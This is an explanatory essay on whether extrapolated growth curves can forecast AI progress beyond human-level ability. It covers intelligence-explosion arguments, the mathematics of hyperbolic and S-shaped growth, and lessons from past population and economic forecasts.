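# Whether extrapolated growth curves can model AI progress beyond human-level ability

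## What it means to draw the curve past human-level AI

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend a growth curve. The forecaster picks a measure of AI ability, fits a curve to its past values, and continues the curve into the future. For a year or two ahead, this is ordinary trend forecasting. It becomes more contentious when the curve passes human ability, because AI systems could by then be doing the research that produces better AI systems, and nobody has data on how progress would go under those conditions. Some forecasters think the curve would bend sharply upward, while others expect it to flatten or doubt that the chosen measure would still be meaningful.

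A well-known example is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he started from the trend in algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance. He estimated that efficiency had been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of roughly 3.2), which adds up to five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) over ten years. He projected that once AI could do the work of AI researchers, those ten years of progress could happen in one year or less. Efficiency would then double about every three weeks instead of about every seven months.

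The projection is based on a count of researchers. A leading AI lab in 2024 had a few hundred researchers and engineers. Aschenbrenner expected that by 2027 the chips available for running AI models could support the equivalent of perhaps 100 million. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write), so 100 million such researchers working around the clock would produce about 14 trillion tokens a day. He estimated that this would speed up progress only tenfold, because the new researchers would have to share limited computing power for their experiments. He also described a slower start, in which AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by three times or more a year later, and by ten times or more in 2028 or 2029.

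The early part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up fairly well. *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective* (Delisle, 2025) compared his figures for 2024 to 2027 with public data and found that most of them were accurate. Those figures cover the period before the predicted leap past human-level AI, which has not happened yet. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The idea of such a leap has also spread well beyond Aschenbrenner's essay. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict many years of progress in a matter of months.

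### What AI progress is made of

AI developers work with four main inputs: computing power (or compute), algorithms, data and researchers. Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform when a lab trains a model, runs it, or tests an idea. Algorithms are the methods, such as the model's design and training procedure. Data are the text, code, images and worked problems the model learns from. Researchers think up changes to the other three, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results.

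These inputs can partly stand in for one another. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, the lab is about as well off as if it had bought ten times as many chips. Forecasters therefore often combine algorithmic progress and computation into "effective compute", which is what Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude measure. But researchers and chips are also complements. Most ideas in AI have to be tested in experiments, so a lab that hires many more researchers without buying chips will leave some of them waiting for results.

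Until recently, a lab could add research labour only by hiring people. If AI can do research as well as people can, the supply of research labour also depends on how many chips the lab has and how efficiently its models run on them. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a common way of modelling this, in which total AI labour is compute multiplied by efficiency. A better algorithm then has the same effect as a larger research staff, which can look for still better algorithms. Because of this loop, the growth curve might change shape around the human level. Without it, there would be little reason to expect a change there.

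### What counts as human-level

"Human-level" can refer to several standards. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

For the feedback loop, it matters more whether AI can do the relevant cognitive work, above all AI research, as well as skilled people do. A system could match the average person in general intelligence and be of no use to a lab, or be useful to a lab without matching the average person. Aschenbrenner stressed that the loop can begin without AI being able to run a biology laboratory or control a robot, because AI researchers work on computers.

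Even this standard does not pick out a single date. AI abilities are uneven, and Aschenbrenner expected that by the time a system matched people at the hardest part of AI research, it would be far ahead of them at easier parts such as coding. Partial automation is also already having effects. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour (an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps). That ratio measures effort, and it does not mean that research was going four times as fast. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results, and the company expects overall progress to lag behind such metrics.

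Still, a large speed-up could come before full automation. METR (2026) criticized a risk report by Anthropic for, among other things, overlooking this possibility. Anthropic had said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in July 2026, used this figure to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an individual researcher there could do. If he is right, recent data already include some of the feedback that forecasters associate with human-level AI, and a curve fitted to those data combines a period of mostly human research with one in which AI helped a good deal.

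### Good's argument and Chalmers's restatement

The argument for expecting an upward bend is much older than the data. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Ord points out that the explosion requires this process to repeat, which Good left implicit. The first machine must build a second, and the second a third, with each better than its predecessor at AI research as well as at everything else.

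Chalmers turned this into an argument with three explicit premises: there will be AI (the equivalence premise); if there is AI, there will soon be AI+ (the extension premise); and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (the amplification premise). Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban, or lack of interest.

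Good's reasoning supports the amplification premise, and Chalmers explicitly frames the repetition as a mathematical induction. If every machine can create a successor that is better than itself by at least some fixed ratio, enough steps will reach any level of intelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

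Much depends on that thesis. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase over the starting level, and each machine builds a successor that is 10% more intelligent, 49 generations are enough. In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above the starting level, even though each machine is still more intelligent than the one that built it.

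Chalmers also showed that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, plausibly programming ability, and that capacity must correlate with others that people care about, such as the ability to do science. Without that correlation, programming ability could grow explosively while science advanced much as before.

The argument does not supply a growth curve, so anyone who wants to draw one needs numbers from elsewhere. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion as a *rapid* increase to superintelligence, but the induction counts generations and does not specify how long each one takes. To get from generations to dates, he adds the assumption that the new systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain. Even then, he commits only to "within decades" for each of the last two steps.

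### Extending a trend and modelling its causes

One way to draw the curve is to extend a past trend, such as the growth in METR's time horizon. This is the length of task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need to do it. The 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At the faster rate, a horizon of ten hours would grow to 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work, in three years. Anyone who extends the trend this way assumes that whatever has been driving the growth will continue at the same strength, but they don't need to know what it is.

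The post's own forecast departs from the extrapolated line. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success) accounts for a sizable share of labs' spending on compute. A lab can multiply a small budget item many times over, but an item that already makes up much of the budget can grow only about as fast as the whole budget does. Because this forecast is based on causes, it can differ from the trend even when the trend has fitted every past observation.

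The case for modelling causes is even stronger beyond human-level AI, because the argument is that one of the causes will change. Automated researchers will replace human ones, and their numbers will grow as AI progresses. Extending the old trend line assumes that this change makes no difference, while drawing a steeper one requires some account of how much difference it makes. Aschenbrenner's projection combines extrapolation with a causal argument. He took the rate of half an order of magnitude a year from the trend, then multiplied it by ten based on an argument about research labour. More formal models specify how the rate of improvement depends on labour, compute and past discoveries. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented one such model for METR, asking whether the feedback from automated research could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

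Causal models also rely on extrapolation. They require an estimate of how strongly research effort affects progress, and the data for that estimate come from a period when people did nearly all the research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a related argument about the intelligence explosion. Many quantities grow quickly for a while and then slow down, so even if AI is improving at an exponential or faster rate today, defenders of the hypothesis still have to give reasons why such rates would continue while intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude.

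Some of the models describe hyperbolic growth, which speeds up so much that the modelled quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this to happen in reality. The modellers claim only that the curve fits better than equally simple alternatives over some substantial range, and that it stops fitting before the infinite point. That range can be large even if the time is short. Suppose a quantity takes twelve months to double, then six, then three, and so on. The model reaches infinity after 24 months, and it completes its first ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, less than a day before that. If reality departed from the model only in that last day, the model would have described nearly everything of interest. Aschenbrenner likewise said that the growth he foresaw would have limits. He thought five more orders of magnitude of algorithmic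 efficiency plausible and 25 impossible, because 25 would mean training a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system of 2023, with about ten arithmetic operations.

### The argument in five premises

A forecaster who draws a steep curve well past human-level AI therefore relies on more than Good's argument. The forecast needs a measure of progress, a shape for the curve, a mechanism that drives the growth, and enough room for that mechanism to keep working. These requirements amount to five premises. How much the forecast suffers if a premise is false depends on which one it is. A curve may still be accurate below a ceiling, but it describes nothing once its measure has lost its meaning.

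1. Some measure of AI ability keeps its meaning above the human level. This premise fails if the measure tops out, if its units stop corresponding to anything people care about, or if an equally reasonable measure of the same systems gives a curve of a different shape.

2. Past data pick out one curve. It fails if several curves fit the record about equally well and diverge soon after the last observation.

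3. AI's own research can keep growth going despite diminishing returns. It fails if each improvement makes the next one so much harder to find that the additional research labour cannot make up for it.

4. No slower input holds the whole back. A single indispensable input would be enough to defeat this one, whether that is computing power for experiments, a task that only people can do, or a step that takes a fixed amount of time.

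5. The ceilings lie far above the human level. The premise is false if physics, the available energy, or the limits of a particular kind of chip or algorithm stop the growth soon after AI has caught up with skilled people.

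## Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

The curves that forecasters draw through AI progress mostly come from one kind of equation, in which the speed of growth depends on the level already reached. Call that level A. It could stand for a benchmark index, a time horizon or the efficiency of algorithms. The expression dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. Economists usually write the dependence as a power:

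dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k scales the speed of growth, and the growth exponent p determines the shape of the curve. Whenever A doubles, the speed of growth is multiplied by 2^p, so it doubles if p is 1, quadruples if p is 2, and rises by only 41% if p is one half.

People usually describe growth as a percentage rate, which is the speed divided by the level, or kA^(p−1). If p equals 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, the rate falls as A rises, and growth is slower than exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic.

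### Solving the equations

For p = 1, the solution is A = A0·e^(kt), where A0 is the starting level and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.693/k, whatever the value of A. A eventually passes any given level, but it is finite on every date.

For other values of p, collect everything that contains A on one side, which gives A^(−p) dA = k dt, and add up both sides from the start to time t. The result is

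A^(1−p) = A0^(1−p) − (p−1)kt

Suppose p is above 1. The left side then shrinks as A grows, and it can only be zero if A is infinite. The right side falls in a straight line, losing (p−1)k every year, so it hits zero on a definite date:

t* = A0^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

This is the finite-time singularity. If p is below 1, the line rises instead of falling, and A grows as a power of time (the square of time when p is one half, for example). A singularity can occur even if the equation does not hold exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if A always grows at a rate of at least kA^p, for some p above 1, then it reaches infinity no later than t*.

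The straight line also gives a way to look for hyperbolic growth in real data, which for p = 2 means plotting 1/A against time. Yakovenko (2025) plotted the inverse of world population against time in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The points fall along a nearly straight line from about 1800 to 2000 and then bend away from it before reaching zero.

Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. With p = 2, each takes half as long, as with the quantity that doubles in twelve months, then six, then three. With p = 1.2, each takes about 13% less time. Infinitely many doublings still fit into a finite time, because doubling times that shrink by a fixed percentage add up to a finite total.

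Any p above 1 produces a singularity. Moravec (2003) worked out in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that moving p towards 1 delays the singularity but never removes it. If A starts at 1 and k is 0.7 a year, A becomes infinite after 1.4 years for p = 2, 14 years for p = 1.1, and 143 years for p = 1.01. A small error in p can therefore shift the predicted date by more than a century.

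The logistic curve, the most common S-curve, adds a limit to exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

The capital K is the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away. The speed peaks when A is at half the ceiling, and this is the inflection point, where the curve stops bending upward and starts to flatten. The solution is

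A = K·A0·e^(kt) / (K − A0 + A0·e^(kt))

Verhulst, who proposed the equation, had population in mind and expected exhausted resources to slow its growth.

### Three curves from the same start

Suppose three quantities all start at 1 with k = 0.7 a year, or 70% a year compounded continuously. One is exponential, one is hyperbolic with p = 1.2, and one is logistic with a ceiling of 100. The exponential doubles each year, rather than gaining 70%, because of the continuous compounding. The logistic curve grows very slightly slower than the others at first because it is already at 1% of its ceiling.

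| Years | Logistic, K = 100 | Exponential | Hyperbolic, p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.06 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 16.4 | 60.6 |
| 5 | 25.1 | 33.1 | 411.5 |
| 7 | 57.6 | 134.3 | 312.5 million |

In the hyperbolic column, A^(−0.2) starts at 1 and falls by 0.14 a year. After five years it is 0.3, so A is 0.3^(−5), or 411.5. After 1/0.14, or about 7.1, years, A^(−0.2) reaches zero and A becomes infinite. At that point the exponential curve is at 148 and the logistic curve is at 60.

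After one year, all three curves are within 7% of each other, a gap that could easily be noise because measurements of AI ability are rough. After two years the hyperbola is 27% above the exponential, but the difference can still be hard to spot because a forecaster does not know k in advance and will pick whatever value fits best. An exponential that grows at 82% a year instead of 70% matches the hyperbola at the start and after two years, and is at most about 7% too high in between. By year five, it gives 61, while the hyperbola gives 411.5.

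The ceiling is even harder to estimate from early data. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, the logistic curve would reach 4.04 after two years instead of 3.94. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain plenty of information about the initial growth rate but almost none about the ceiling, because the term containing the ceiling has hardly any effect yet. They also describe a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling and bend only after that. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken below the halfway point would not be enough to work out where the ceiling is.

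Even when the true curve is known to be logistic, noise makes its ceiling hard to estimate from early data. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy measurements from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These are averages over many trials, and a forecaster with only one history faces far more uncertainty.

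Fitted S-curves tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. One paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times as many cases. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that the slowdown sets in early and then eases off. The same caution applies when an S-curve fitted to AI progress suggests that it is about to level off.

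Growth that looks exponential in early data can later accelerate towards infinity, just as it can level off. To describe population growth before 1700, Yakovenko changed the minus sign in the logistic equation to a plus, which gives dA/dt = kA(1 + A/K). This curve also starts out nearly exponential, but it turns into a hyperbola once A is well above K. With the numbers used above, it reaches 2.03 after one year, compared with 1.99 for the logistic curve. After 6.6 years, the logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling and Yakovenko's curve has reached infinity.

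### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, all growth that is faster than exponential leads to a singularity. It is tempting to assume that this is true in general, but Ord shows that it is not. His main example is

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A itself grows at a constant percentage rate. It is therefore an ordinary exponential, finite on every date, and so A must be finite on every date as well. The solution is A0^(e^t), an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially, and mathematicians call this doubly exponential growth. (A has to start above 1, since log 1 is zero.)

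Such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises slightly with their number, in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from each other's work. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred a similar form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), partly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

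The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones make the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a Type I growth explosion, growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every moment, while in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. In their model, automating all production of goods leads to Type I, because the growth rate of output then rises with the level of technology, which grows exponentially. Automating all research leads to Type II, provided that existing ideas make new ones easier to find.

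Doubly exponential and hyperbolic curves can look alike for quite a while. The doubly exponential curve given by dA/dt = 0.7A(1 + 0.2 log A), again starting at 1, reaches 2.12 after one year, while the hyperbola with p = 1.2 reaches 2.13. After two years they are at 5.03 and 5.17, and after five years at 159 and 411.5. When the hyperbola reaches infinity, the doubly exponential curve is at about 5,400.

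The hyperbola and the doubly exponential curve differ in how their percentage growth rates rise. Each doubling of A multiplies the rate by 1.15 on the hyperbola and adds about ten percentage points to it on the doubly exponential curve. Starting from 70%, one doubling raises the rate to 80.4% on the hyperbola and 79.7% on the doubly exponential curve, and the gap becomes easy to measure only after several more doublings.

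Growth without a singularity can still outpace hyperbolic growth over the range that matters. If the logarithm has its full weight, dA/dt = 0.7A(1 + log A), and the curve passes 80 trillion by year five. The hyperbola overtakes it only in the last second before reaching infinity.

### The condition for a singularity

All these cases follow from one rule. Write the equation as dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. When the speed of growth is f(A), a small step upward of size dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the steps from the starting level to infinity gives the total time for the climb:

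t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

If this integral converges to a finite number, there is a singularity on that date. If it diverges, A never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral gives the earlier formula for t* when p is above 1 and diverges when p is 1 or less.

For f(A) = A log A, the integral of 1/f up to a level A is log(log A) plus a constant. This grows without limit, but extremely slowly. If t is in years and A starts at e, A reaches 10^100 after 5.4 years and 10^1000 after 7.7. Each further tenfold increase in the exponent takes another 2.3 years, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time.

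A small change to a growth equation can determine whether it produces a singularity. Moravec found that dA/dt = A(1 + log A), with A starting at 1, gives a double exponential, while squaring the term in brackets produces a singularity at t = 1. He also found intermediate equations, with extra factors such as the logarithm of the logarithm, that give triple and quadruple exponentials but no singularity.

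A curve can also satisfy the condition without looking explosive early on. With f(A) = e^A, A grows modestly for nearly the whole period, and the curve lags behind every hyperbola with the same date of infinity until close to the end, but it still reaches infinity on that date.

Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that a singularity is coming. Suppose a measure of AI ability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, it reaches 0.1t after t months. The logarithm of A is the running total of these rates, 0.05t², so A grows as e^(0.05t²). A would increase by a factor of about 1,300 after a year and about three trillion after two years, but it would remain finite at every date. The growth rate equals the square root of 0.2 log A, which rises more slowly than log A. The curve therefore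 grows faster than an exponential but more slowly than a double exponential, even though its first three data points could easily be mistaken for the start of a hyperbola.

### The range in which an infinite model is useful

The economist Robert Solow objected to models that reach infinity in finite time. He said it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually, and quite another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Roodman (2020) quotes the remark in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study of economic output since 10,000 BCE. Like other users of such models, Roodman expects them to hold only over a limited range.

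The example curves show how wide the useful range can be. Multiplying the right-hand side of the equation for the p = 1.2 hyperbola by (1 − A/1,000,000) gives the curve a ceiling of one million. The new curve reaches 100,000 after about 6.4 years, only a week later than the original, and 500,000 about a month later than the original. The plain hyperbola can therefore safely be used to estimate when A will reach 100,000, even though it becomes infinite less than nine months after that point.

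With a ceiling of 100 instead of a million, the delay would already be six months at a level of 50. The hyperbola is more useful the further the ceiling lies above the levels the forecaster cares about, but the curve contains no information about where the ceiling is.

Sometimes the events of interest all happen before the growth curves separate. *Cancer recurrence times from a branching process model* (2019) compares exponential and logistic growth of a first tumour that can seed others elsewhere in the body. With the paper's estimated parameter values, the choice of curve made no difference to the results, because the new tumours very probably began while the two curves still coincided. The choice may also make no difference to an AI forecaster who only needs to know when systems will reach some moderately higher level.

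Growth can also stop following a hyperbola even when no ceiling is near. Roodman notes that real innovations take time to spread, whereas his equations treat progress as infinitely many infinitely small steps. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth can continue at an enormous pace but cannot reach infinity by a fixed date. Explosive growth does not necessarily lead to a plateau, either. When Roodman added natural resources to one of his models and let the growing economy use them up, output shot up and then collapsed.

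### What a finite stretch of growth leaves open

The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but any set of data covers only a limited range. If f(A) were proportional to A^1.2 up to a level of one million and to A^0.9 above it, there would be no singularity, yet all the data from below one million would match a hyperbola perfectly. Growth could just as well be slow at first and reach a singularity later. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

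Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about what data can show. They propose tracking the ratio of the percentage increase in the speed of growth to the percentage increase in A. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, that ratio is p, so a value above 1 would point to runaway growth. In the example just given, the test would return 1.2 at every level below one million. That would correctly describe those levels, but the theorem about reaching infinity requires the speed of growth to stay above kA^p at every higher level too. Ord treats a measured ratio above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and suggests also watching whether the ratio is rising or falling, which seems the most that such a test can support.

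The problem is worse if the equation changes around the human level. In Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), human engineers of fixed intelligence design the AI at first, so its intelligence grows exponentially. Once the AI matches the engineers, it takes over the design work, and its own rising intelligence replaces their fixed intelligence in the equation. As an illustration, Kendiukhov assumes that AI improves as fast as computer processors, doubling every 18 months, and must become 100 times as capable to catch up. The exponential phase then lasts about ten years. After that, p jumps from 1 to 2, and the AI's intelligence in the model becomes infinite 2.2 years later.

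The exponent's jump to 2 is an assumption. Kendiukhov also works through other exponents and a logarithmic version that never reaches infinity, and adjusting k makes each of them match the same ten years of exponential growth. A forecaster in the ninth year could therefore fit the data very well but couldn't tell which version was right. Kendiukhov expects the data to be more helpful if AI takes over the engineering gradually, because growth should then start to rise above the exponential trend before AI has fully caught up with people. That early bend would give some indication of the curve that follows.

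## How earlier exponential and hyperbolic forecasts turned out

A hyperbola fitted to world population once put the date of infinity at Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The forecast came from Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a short paper in the journal *Science*. The three gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve of best fit:

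N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (13 November 2026), the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N becomes infinite. The exponent p in the growth equation is about 2.01, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

Von Foerster and colleagues had a reason to expect such a curve. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food and predators find them more easily. People can communicate, so they can also cooperate. The paper treats humanity as a single coalition in a game against nature, one that plays better the more members it has. If that is right, the growth rate should rise with population, and von Foerster and colleagues estimated from the data how steeply it rises.

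The curve fit past data very well, typically missing the historical estimates by about 7%. Using the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the authors had to extend the curve by only 4% of the period it already covered, and they thought they could date doomsday to within about ten years. They meant the forecast partly as a joke and partly as a warning. It applied only if population kept growing as it had for two millennia, and they wanted governments to prevent this by cutting the birth rate roughly in half.

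The table compares their formula with later estimates. The estimates up to 1950 come from DeLong (1998), and the last two are the usual modern figures.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1750 | 684 million | 720 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
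| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

The formula is far from these estimates for the ancient world and reasonably close to them from 1750 to 2000, but it fails completely within the following twenty years.

The growth rate showed that the forecast was failing much earlier than the total population did. The formula implies annual growth of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), or 1.7% in 1968, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Roodman notes that actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. Because growth had exceeded the formula's rate in the 1960s, the total stayed on schedule long after the peak. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date and 26 years after growth began to slow, there were still more people than the formula predicted.

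### Why population followed a hyperbola and then left it

The economist Michael Kremer later explained the curve more precisely in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). One of the two assumptions in his model is that more people produce more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea once someone has it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large improves its technology at twice the percentage rate.

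The other assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that land is limited, so population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, and only better technology can then support more people. Collins (2013) writes in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* that population growth rapidly consumes any gain in income. Together, the assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself. This is the hyperbolic equation with p = 2, very close to what Von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

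Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on the shape of the world curve. If the mechanism is real, societies isolated from one another should have advanced faster if they started with more people. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age created a natural experiment by cutting the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and from each other. Kremer found that the societies with larger starting populations did advance faster, both in technology and in population growth. There are only a few such cases, and they differed in much besides population, but they support the causal explanation in a way that another well-fitting curve could not.

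The exponent p is less certain than the mechanism. Two of Kremer's estimates are 2.03 and 2.22, while David Roodman, using a different statistical method and population data through 2019, estimated about 1.5. All three values imply a singularity, but on very different dates.

Kremer's feedback loop also shows why the hyperbolic forecast failed after 1960. The loop needs extra income to lead to extra people, and in the second half of the twentieth century it stopped doing so. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that average births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a cut of roughly this size, and most of it happened without the taxes on large families they had discussed. One leading explanation is that better technology made education more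 valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

Population growth slowed because people became richer and chose smaller families, and shortages of food or space had little to do with it. No one could have predicted this from two thousand years of population data, because for nearly all of that time most people had lived close to subsistence. Kremer claimed only that the growth rate had been proportional to population over most of history.

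### A sequence of exponentials, or one accelerating curve

World output has been harder to interpret than population, because it kept growing quickly after birth rates fell. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that its history was a hyperbola. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) modelled two million years of world output as a few long periods of exponential growth. In the model, output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming. The underlying doubling time for industry was 6.3 years, though the transition to industry was slow and still under way.

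Hanson's model fitted the data with an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison somewhat favors the exponentials, since they had eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola had three. A fairer test is to fit a model to early data and check its predictions against later data. A simple sum of exponentials fitted only to figures up to 1900 predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. Hanson's preferred, more elaborate version, in which one growth mode can blend gradually into the next, predicted only 22-fold.

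Hanson assumed that the next phase would differ from industry about as much as earlier phases had differed from their predecessors. Each had grown more than a hundred times faster than the one before, and a similar jump from industry would cut the doubling time of the world economy to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. His forecast of the timing was much vaguer, with the change due in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on how he measured the length of a phase.

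The figure in weeks is hard to rely on because it rests on three past jumps, including the change from growth in animal brain size to growth in human output. The preferred model has also done poorly since Hanson published it. In the model, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year by then, or a doubling every 12.6 years. World output actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

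In Hanson's model, a new growth mode should start as a small part of the economy that is already growing at the speed the whole economy will later reach. Hanson observed that the number of scientific journals had been doubling about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. In this model, growth in total output could look steady shortly before a jump, and the early evidence would be in one fast-growing sector.

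Roodman went back to a single accelerating curve but added randomness. In this model, output tends to grow faster as it gets larger, while random shocks, such as the Black Death or an early invention, push it up or down. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, the model gives an exponent of p = 1.55, and actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories.

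In the median run from 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Other choices of data give 2041 and 2060. Fitting the model to population instead of output moves the median to 2175, presumably because birth rates have fallen. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible rather than certain, but for output the chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 10^69.

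That probability assumes the model is right, and there are signs that it isn't. When Roodman fitted the model to the data available before each date and used it to predict the next value, actual output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and lower than predicted in every observation since 1990. The predicted explosion has also moved later as data were added, from a median year of 2031 with data through 2000 to 2047 with data through 2019.

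The simple hyperbola drawn through the same data can soon be clearly tested. It puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times the 2019 level, which would have required growth of about 11% a year from 2019. A far lower figure would not settle what happens later. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and he regards AI as the most plausible cause of another. He also takes the model's instability as a warning that growth could end in collapse.

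Hanson expects growth to jump to a new constant rate in the next phase, while in Roodman's curve growth keeps accelerating. If AI did cause a jump, the two could be hard to tell apart at first, since the growth rate initially rises in both. In Hanson's version, the rate would then level off.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts concern technology, above all the price of computation. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he proposed the "law of accelerating returns", the idea that the rate of change in evolutionary systems, including technology, tends to increase exponentially. He expanded on it in a 2001 essay, where he predicted that there would be roughly 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The figure comes from a rate of progress that doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at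 its final rate, the first contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, and so on, for a total of 20,460.

Kurzweil's mathematical model has three quantities: the computing power that a dollar buys, the knowledge of how to build computers, and the amount spent on computation. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and computers help to produce more knowledge. These two assumptions alone give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending grow exponentially too, which puts more computers to work on producing knowledge. Growth becomes doubly exponential but stays finite at every date.

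Kurzweil expects a "singularity" around 2045, by which he means change so fast that it amounts to a rupture in human history, not a point at which anything becomes infinite. His forecast therefore avoids the objection that discredited the 2026 doomsday forecast, but it is also harder to refute, because people can disagree about what counts as a rupture.

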